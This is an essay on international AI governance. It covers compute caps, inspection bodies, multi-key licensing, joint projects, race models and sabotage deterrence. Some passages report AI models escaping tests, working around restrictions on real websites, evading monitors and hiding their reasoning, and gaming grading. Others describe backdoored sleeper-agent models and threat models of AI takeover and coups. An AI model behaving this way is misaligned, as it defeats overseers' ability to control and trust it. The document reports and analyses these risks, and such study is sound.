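Both sides had understood the plan correctly. A veto would have let Moscow cheat and then block the punishment, but without one, a Western majority could have governed part of the Soviet economy. Giving every country one vote doesn't reassure a country that expects to lose by ten to two, even if the rule looks fair.

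Chinese commentators now make a similar complaint about AI. According to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". A cap on training agreed today would leave the United States with several times as much compute as China, much as Baruch's timetable would have left it the only country with atomic bombs for a while. An American could truthfully reply that the advantage already exists and the cap would only stop it from growing, but this is unlikely to persuade Beijing.

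### How one state can capture an international body

A state can take over an international body through its budget and choice of staff, without winning its votes. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused Bustani of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its money. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have put inspectors there while the United States was building a case for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful a year later, but by then the organisation had a new head.

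Inspectors can also work for two employers at once. Many of those who searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s were on loan from governments that still paid their salaries. In January 1999, American newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used the mission as cover for listening to Iraqi military communications. Iraq had always called the inspectors spies, and the revelation made that very hard to deny. The UN replaced the mission with one whose inspectors were UN employees. AI inspectors would face the same temptation to spy, because they would have access to some of the most valuable commercial and military secrets in the world.

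Voting rules can openly favour one state. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them on its own.

Technical standards attract less attention because they look like a matter for engineers. In 2006 the American standards agency approved a method of generating the random numbers that encryption relies on, and an international standard also included it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the National Security Agency had designed the method so that it could predict the numbers. The standards agency dropped the method the following year. An AI safety test could secretly give its designers a similar advantage, or a political one. China already requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and since July 2025 the Trump administration has required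 the models it buys to be free of what it considers ideological bias. Either government would be tempted to write its own political views into a global test.

Strong states also obtain exemptions. The main nuclear treaty lets five countries keep their bombs. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group of countries that controls nuclear exports to let India buy fuel and reactors, although India had never signed the treaty and had tested weapons. An AI agreement would face the same pressure to exempt military computers. MIRI's draft allows lighter physical inspection of military computing sites, and the two countries with vetoes have the most to exempt.

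None of these episodes led to anything like world rule. The bodies had little power of their own, so a state that captured one gained only some intelligence or a director who suited it. States would have a much stronger reason to capture a body that could switch off the world's largest computers or that had the only advanced AI.

### What China and the United States have proposed

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that promised to help poorer countries gain access to AI and gave the UN a central role. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) that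 WAICO had 38 founding members by early November and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

The organisation's tasks are civilian. They include providing training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. It cannot inspect data centres or cap training runs. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks it could one day produce binding rules, which UN bodies would find hard to ignore.

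On paper, China does not control the organization. Each member has one vote in the governing council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend, so if all 38 ratify, a meeting would need at least 26 of them. At a meeting of that size, 18 votes would be enough to pass a proposal. At a full meeting, China would need 12 other countries to help it block one.

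The early period is less secure because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that two members could then hold a valid meeting. He says one vote would be enough to pass a decision, but this is true only if the other member abstains. China and one close partner could therefore write the financial regulations and choose the first officials before most signatories had a vote.

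China's other advantages don't depend on votes. The headquarters is in Shanghai, China is far ahead of the other members in AI, and the funding rules allow gifts from governments, companies and individuals with the council's approval. The agreement forbids gifts that would distort the organisation's purposes, but a council whose members rely on Chinese training and models may not check closely for distortion. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, leaves open whether members will have a real say or will in effect adopt Chinese-led standards.

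"Human control" of AI can also mean different things. Xi says AI must stay under human control, and most people who fear superintelligence would agree. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) observes that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. An agreement on human control could therefore protect people from machines without settling which people are in control.

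Veronika Blablová, quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms, since much of what China offers is training and development. Little is known about how WAICO will work or who will pay for it. But it fits China's wider shift from building infrastructure and promoting technical standards to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance, as described in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026).

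The United States has rejected global institutions more bluntly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. So even this administration accepts some international verification, at least when it can lead the effort and AI is the tool for checking.

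Washington has also built its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories by June 2026, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. One project will speed trusted shipments of chips and minerals through customs, beginning in Panama. Its purpose is commercial, but a system that records where chips come from and where they go would also meet a large part of the needs of a treaty on compute.

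| Body | Who leads it | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | China | 38 founding members | Training, technology sharing and common standards |
| Pax Silica | United States | 24 signatories | Secures supplies of chips and minerals |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations | All 193 member states | Holds discussions; the second session is due in May 2027 |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | United Nations | 40 experts | Reports on the evidence without recommending policies |

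American officials want influence over the rules that other countries adopt. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying during the May summit that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". The paper interprets this as a bid to dominate global norms. Many Americans would describe WAICO the same way. Each government seems to believe that its own institution helps other countries and that its rival's is meant to control them.

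### What other countries fear

Countries outside this rivalry have a third worry, that the United States and China will agree to rule jointly. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries the remaining 10%. When Trump announced a meeting with Xi in October 2025, he called it "the G2", a name for a group of only those two countries.

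The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for unequal controls. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and the final text allowed five countries to have nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them. The former West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared it to the wartime American plan to strip Germany of its industry. India refused to sign, and France and China stayed out until 1992. Yet nearly every other country eventually joined, because the treaty protected them from their neighbours' nuclear weapons and promised them help with nuclear power. The nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament, but they have not yet disarmed.

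A joint pause on AI could repeat this bargain on harsher terms. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but a country barred from building advanced AI might have to rent it from the two countries that set the rules. If those two also kept their existing models for their own armies and companies, Brazilians and Indians would see the pause as much like the locked-in advantage that Xin accuses the Americans of wanting.

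Many governments care more about getting access to AI than about preventing a catastrophe. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. These governments are unlikely to support an agreement that offers them only restrictions.

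Some countries avoid choosing a side. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between hegemons and the giant cloud companies. India's World notes that WAICO's founders included no Western or strongly Western-aligned country, which limits its use as a meeting place.

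Smaller countries have some bargaining power. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make machines, chips or materials that neither superpower can quickly replace. A treaty on compute needs their cooperation, so they could ask for a share of control in return. Poorer countries have no such leverage, unless they can make the two superpowers compete to supply them.

### A body that only inspects

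The most cautious way to prevent a takeover is to give the international body very little power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The aviation body audits governments, and each government polices its own airlines. An AI body modelled on it would need few staff and no means of shutting down anyone's computers.

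A member could still use the inspectors as spies, or treat an unfavourable report as an excuse for war. To make this harder, the body could pay its own inspectors, send them in teams of mixed nationality and give both superpowers the same readings. Governments could also refuse particular inspectors, as they can with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A strong state could still ignore the body and act alone, as it can today.

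This arrangement largely answers the fear of a world dictatorship, because a tyrant who captured the body would control only its files and inspectors. It does much less to stop a rival nation that breaks the agreement. In 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board of governors reported Iran to the UN Security Council, but Iran went on enriching uranium for years. Individual governments would decide whether to punish a violator, through sanctions or perhaps the threat of sabotage. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think a shared interest in safety could help.

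### Several keys for the largest clusters

A stronger system would prevent anyone from running a very large cluster of chips without other parties' consent. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. Similarly, the organisation that manages the internet's addresses needs at least three of seven trusted people to be present before it can use the digital master key that protects the address system.

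For AI, it could work like this:

1. Each large cluster has chips that stop unless they receive a new digital licence, perhaps once a week.
2. Several governments or institutions each hold one key.
3. A licence is valid only if enough of them sign it.
4. If too many refuse, the cluster stops when the old licence runs out.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five keyholders and a would-be tyrant has a 10% chance of gaining control of each, independently of the others.

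| Signatures needed to run | Chance that the tyrant can run the cluster alone | Chance that the tyrant can shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring more signatures makes a cluster harder to misuse, but it also lets more parties stop the cluster, or threaten to, by refusing to sign. Four or five signatures might be sensible for an experimental training run, where a needless shutdown is a nuisance. A needless shutdown of the computers that run hospitals and banks could be a disaster, and a country that depended on foreign signatures to keep them running would have lost much of its independence. A system of keys should therefore cover as few computers as possible. This gets harder as training gets cheaper, or if the same chips are used for both training and essential services.

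The calculation also assumes that the keyholders are independent. In 1946, ten of the twelve countries on the UN commission voted together. If three of five keyholders are close allies, a single joint decision by them could satisfy a rule that requires three signatures. The best keyholders would be countries that distrust each other, plus some that neither superpower can easily pressure. The countries that make essential chip equipment are obvious candidates, but most of them rely on American protection, and China might expect them to vote with the United States.

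The other weakness is that the government hosting a cluster can expel the foreigners and try to make the chips run without a licence. Nobody has yet shown that a chip could resist a determined state for long, so the system might only delay a seizure by weeks or months. In 1946, Oppenheimer's colleagues proposed a partial remedy, which was to spread nuclear plants out so that nobody could seize most of them. Putting clusters in several countries would offer the same protection, but the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power and would have to move or give up a lot of it. The keys also wouldn't control any cluster that its owner had kept secret.

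### One joint project

Some people want to replace the rival projects with a single one. Miotti, who wrote the 2023 draft treaty on a compute cap, co-designed the best-known version. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban larger training runs everywhere else, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same ceiling that MIRI later chose.

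The facility would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build safer ones that were equally capable. It would move on to stronger systems only if it could show they were safe, and would otherwise wait. Every member would receive the early scientific results, such as new medicines. All countries could join, but only carefully selected people would do the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both superpowers.

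Insiders would be best placed to abuse this project. A director with loyal staff, or a host government with soldiers nearby, could seize the only advanced AI in the world, and the ban would leave everyone else without the means to resist. The proposal describes detailed protections against outsiders. The computers would have no internet connection, and the scientists would accept monitoring of their private lives and possible imprisonment for revealing secrets. But the proposal includes no voting rules or way to remove a director, and the same secrecy would make it harder for a scientist to warn the public about a takeover.

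The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. It's a poor example, because secrecy kept the work from an elected official more successfully than from a rival dictator. Vice President Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president, while Soviet spies inside it told Moscow a great deal.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has examined Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, as a possible better model. Intelsat began in 1964 with votes in proportion to investment, which gave the American member 61%. Other countries accepted this because they wanted satellites they could not yet build. New rules in 1973 diluted American control by limiting any one member to 40%. The nuclear treaty has never reduced the power of its five privileged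 members in this way.

But nine years is a long time in AI. At worst, an American majority at Intelsat could have set unfair prices or awarded contracts to friends. The majority owner of a project that built superintelligence could use that system to make its control permanent long before anyone revised the voting rules. Other members would therefore want the limit on votes from the start, and the United States would want something valuable in return for accepting it.

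Intelsat didn't include its founder's main rival either. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A joint AI project led by the United States would probably reassure some allies but leave the race with China unchanged. If both superpowers did join, the fear that a rival would win would become a fear that it would copy the work and leave, or take over the project from inside. Two other Forethought researchers, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argued in 2024 against merging even the Western projects into one, mainly because that would concentrate power.

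### Several laboratories under common rules

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, has proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several democracies. The laboratories would follow common safety rules and work partly on defences against dangerous AI. If a tyrant captured one of them, or its AI escaped control, the others would have similarly capable systems to fight back with. Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They concede that different groups with their own ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than a single site, but they expect a network to be harder to secure and control.

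Suppose there are five laboratories, and each has a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands over a decade. The number is again invented, and the risks are again assumed to be independent. The chance that all five are captured is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is captured is 41%. So the network is much safer than a single laboratory if the other four can contain a captured one, and much more dangerous if they can't. Whether they can depends on whether AI favours attack or defence, and on how close the laboratories are in capability. A captured laboratory that was a year ahead might be able to defeat all the others.

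The common rules would therefore have to keep any laboratory from getting far ahead, perhaps by giving each a similar share of compute and making them exchange safety results. Somebody has to enforce those rules, but an enforcer facing several well-equipped laboratories would be much weaker than the head of a single one, so someone who fears world dictatorship should prefer this arrangement. Separate laboratories might protect the members of a global agreement from the enforcer, as state militias protected the states from the federal government in Deudney's example of the early United States.

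The main practical objection to having five sites is the risk of theft. Each site has its own employees and network to guard, and a lapse at any one of them is enough for a thief. Competition could also return if each government began to treat its laboratory as a national champion and secretly gave it more chips than the rules allowed.

China is the hardest case for this design. If all the laboratories are in democracies, China has the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had in 1946. If one of them is in China, the Chinese government would have a real share of control, but it would also have trained researchers and working machines on its territory if it ever left. The same would be true of the United States, whose departure would probably be even harder for the others to survive.

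## How an unregulated race could end in dictatorship or loss of control

Governments could avoid the dangers of inspectors, keyholders and joint projects by not creating any. Companies and countries would then keep racing to build the most capable AI, and supporters of coordination argue that this race could produce the outcomes that critics of coordination fear. Even without a world authority, one government, company or small group could gain power that nobody else could resist, or developers who were afraid of losing could build AI that none of them controlled.

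### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and only the first one counts. The model has these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
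- *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

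If a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, a careless team can beat a more capable one. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6 scores 0.1, so it loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3. The winning team's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, and the other team has the same incentive to cut. They stop only at a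 safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%.

In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability settle on *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or on complete safety if that is more than 1. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With *μ* at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
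|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. So does knowing more about the teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, two teams have a 3% chance of disaster and five have about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

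In the model, once the teams have adjusted to each other, the most capable one always wins if it knows its own strength. The model therefore gives more reason to worry that fear of a reckless outsider will make the best team reckless too than that the outsider will win.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. If governments behave the same way, a country that widens its lead may make its rival more careless. But players in an experiment have little to lose, and a government that believed its survival was at risk might be more cautious.

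### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, which changes the finding about knowledge. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would ruin both grows as the leader advances. If each immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where it would be content to stop if its rival had stopped too, because the first to stop there knows that the other will notice and do the same. If each is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain.

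Trust also matters, because each company may suspect that the other would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the companies could either both stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make matters worse for a while, because each company is tempted to let the other stop first.

The 2013 result concerns knowledge of how strong a rival is, which can tempt a team to gamble, while the 2026 result concerns knowledge that the rival has stopped, which can reassure the team. An inspection system would therefore do the most good if it showed that training had stopped but revealed little about how capable each side's models were. A power meter outside a data centre comes close to doing both.

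Economists also disagree about whether fear of disaster could slow a race without any agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances steadily. Both race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and purely selfish companies hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, describes a race in which the players keep going however large the shared catastrophe is. If a rival will race anyway, a company suffers the same disaster whether or not it joins in, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision.

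The results differ largely because of what each company expects its restraint to achieve. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the true risk and agree about it, unlike the heads of real AI companies, the most optimistic of whom has the least reason to stop.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan starts from a scenario in which the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a single rule set the share of compute that every company spent on making AI more capable, chosen to maximise the companies' joint value, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. A rule that could delay progress by no more than a year would only reduce the chance to 47%. Because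 the 75% is an assumption, the useful result is how much of the assumed danger comes from competition.

The American government has so far asked AI companies for audits rather than limits on how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026 six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. If every company in the model had to spend 25% of its compute on safety research instead of 5%, they would race faster, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. That is a large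 drop, but the common rule achieves a much larger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

### Whether developers still control their systems

We cannot estimate the likelihood of a disaster from any of these models. By late 2026 there was more direct evidence about control. OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. In October Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. OpenAI, one of the leading companies in the race, did halt the training of its most capable models for eleven days in September, after one of them gained limited internet access.

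Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this method is getting weaker. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated environments, the models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

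These tests show what models can do when told to, which is different from what they would do on their own. But a developer who can't see a model's reasoning has more trouble telling the two apart.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, said in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading. Such forecasts depend on judgement, and none of the incidents came close to a takeover.

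It is also unclear how much of the trouble comes from competition. A developer with no rivals could make the same mistakes, though it could spend more time fixing them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant expected market pressure to make companies release models even when they privately thought large harms were probable. Another believed the industry could make the race less intense with very easy steps.

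### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions that people who want to race usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. It argues that a country would have to get past three dangers to win.

The first is war. A government that expects its rival to be able to disarm it soon has a reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can. It might use hackers or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed small. Katzke and Futerman think a racing country could escape this danger only under one of these conditions:

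- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and there is no race to win.
- It keeps the project secret. But a project of this size needs so many chips, so much electricity and so many researchers that others would probably notice.
- Its rivals think they can win. But then the race is so close that nobody has time to be careful.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. It can keep foreign spies from stealing the leader's work and erasing its lead, but a rival government that can't steal the work has more reason to attack.

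A race could also end in loss of control. For AI to give one country a decisive advantage over a rival only months behind, it would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

Finally, the United States could win the race and then cease to be a democracy, which would remove the reason for preferring its victory to China's. Whoever controlled the AI system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over foreign states. If the project were run quickly and in secret, the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

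*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes other ways a race could lead to war. AI capability is harder for governments to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. A state that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But leaders who were unsure of this might still be quick to fire.

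The history of nuclear weapons gives the war argument only partial support. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's bomb programme. The Soviets weren't interested, and China tested its first bomb a year later without being attacked. Countries whose nuclear sites have been bombed, such as Iraq and Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. However, a rival's superintelligence might threaten to disarm the United States, which China's first bomb didn't do.

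Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, each government gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, that chance would have to exceed one in three, and at 9.5 it would have to exceed two in three. Above 10, racing is always better and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

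The argument depends on how harmful leaders think victory would be. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, American leaders will race if they see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument also does not apply to people who want a general lead in technology but don't expect superintelligence to be decisive. For those who do expect it to be, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes the other side more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence. An American crash programme could therefore prompt China to race when it otherwise might not.

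### How a few people could seize a country

Anyone who attempts a coup needs other people to go along with it. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law. Many of the soldiers he sent to the parliament avoided using force, and within hours its members voted to end martial law.

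In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary, even in an established democracy. They describe three sources of danger.

AI systems could be openly loyal to a few leaders. A president who replaced soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed only the president would no longer have to persuade people to carry out orders. Armies want weapons that follow orders, so a government could introduce such systems for ordinary military reasons and discover their political use later.

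The loyalty could also be hidden. A company's chief executive, or a skilled employee, could train a model to serve them while it behaved normally in every test. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Armies and ministries might adopt the later models without anyone outside the plot knowing about the loyalty. Experiments have shown that parts of this are possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. But hidden objectives can sometimes be detected. A year later, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and the three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the objective.

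The third danger is that a few people at a company or in a government could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, designing weapons or planning a takeover. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview shows that a company can already reserve a powerful hacking model for itself and a few partners.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no single person have unmonitored use of the most capable models. They also recommend that several parties have access to those models and that armies avoid depending on one supplier. A country could adopt these measures without a treaty, so the danger of coups is mainly an argument for national rules. A race makes such rules harder to keep, because audits take time and governments that feel threatened prefer secrecy. Exclusive access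 to the most capable models would also be a risk in a single international project.

A coup of this kind can succeed only if the AI obeys the plotters, so the same system can't both serve them and escape human control. But the plotters would have to give AI weapons and authority while removing most of the people who could supervise it. If they were wrong to think it would obey them, the AI would end up in control of the country. A dictator whose AI kept obeying could be very hard to remove, for the same reasons as a world regime.

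### Threats of sabotage instead of a treaty

A government might also be able to stop a dangerous project abroad by threatening to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta.

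If one country seemed close to building AI that could dominate other countries, those countries could spy on the project, then secretly tamper with its training runs, then hack its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. Every government would know this in advance, so none would try to win outright. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and that they don't advocate attacks. To keep that situation stable, they want the powers to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, and to build large data centres away from cities.

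This should appeal to people who fear a world government, because it needs no new authority and each country relies on its own spies and weapons. It also addresses the fear of a rival more directly than a unilateral pause does. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways.

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and happens in data centres that also do ordinary work. A government could strike too early and start a conflict over nothing, or wait for proof and act too late. Under mutual assured destruction, each side has to retaliate only after an attack, and the threat works if neither side ever attacks. A government that relies on sabotage has to strike first, against a country that may have nuclear weapons and may not believe the threat.

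Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger secret programme that inspectors discovered a decade later. An AI project that expected attacks would similarly have a reason to disperse, fortify and hide its facilities. Even a successful strike on a data centre would not destroy the researchers' knowledge or any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

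Katzke and Futerman treat the prospect of a first strike as a reason not to race, because a strike could start a war between great powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the same prospect will keep the peace. That can work only if each side knows what would provoke an attack and can see whether the other has done it, which requires much of the monitoring a treaty would. Fudenberg and Koh list their proposal among ways to sustain cooperation between the United States and China, and MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage as a punishment. Threats may therefore be more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. They would not prevent a coup inside the country making them, or an accident with a system that no foreign government had considered worth attacking.

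### Whether many competitors would keep each other in check

Many people who oppose coordination think competition is the best protection against tyranny. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that companies should build AI as fast as they can, that open-source AI should spread freely, and that governments should use AI to defend against people who misuse it. He mainly feared a government-protected cartel of large companies.

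If a dozen developers have similar AI, none of them has exclusive access to the best hacking tools, and if one attacks, the others can use their own AI to detect the attack and fight back. Customers and employees can leave a company they distrust. Rivals also have a reason to find each other's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the flaws they found. This kind of balance seems to exist today, since the gaps between the leading companies and between the United States and China are small.

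A balance of power among competitors would last only if they stayed close in capability. If AI began to improve itself quickly, the leader could pull away before the others responded, and the race would end with one winner. The balance also requires that defenders can keep up with attackers. Better AI helps a company repair its software, but if a dozen companies have AI that can design a pandemic, watching each other doesn't make anyone safer.

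More competitors also mean more chances of an accident and more pressure to hurry. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four, because each company races harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of companies, every company races even though it expects that reaching its goal would leave it worse off. A critic of coordination could accept these results and still prefer competition, believing that tyranny is more likely than an accident, or worse.

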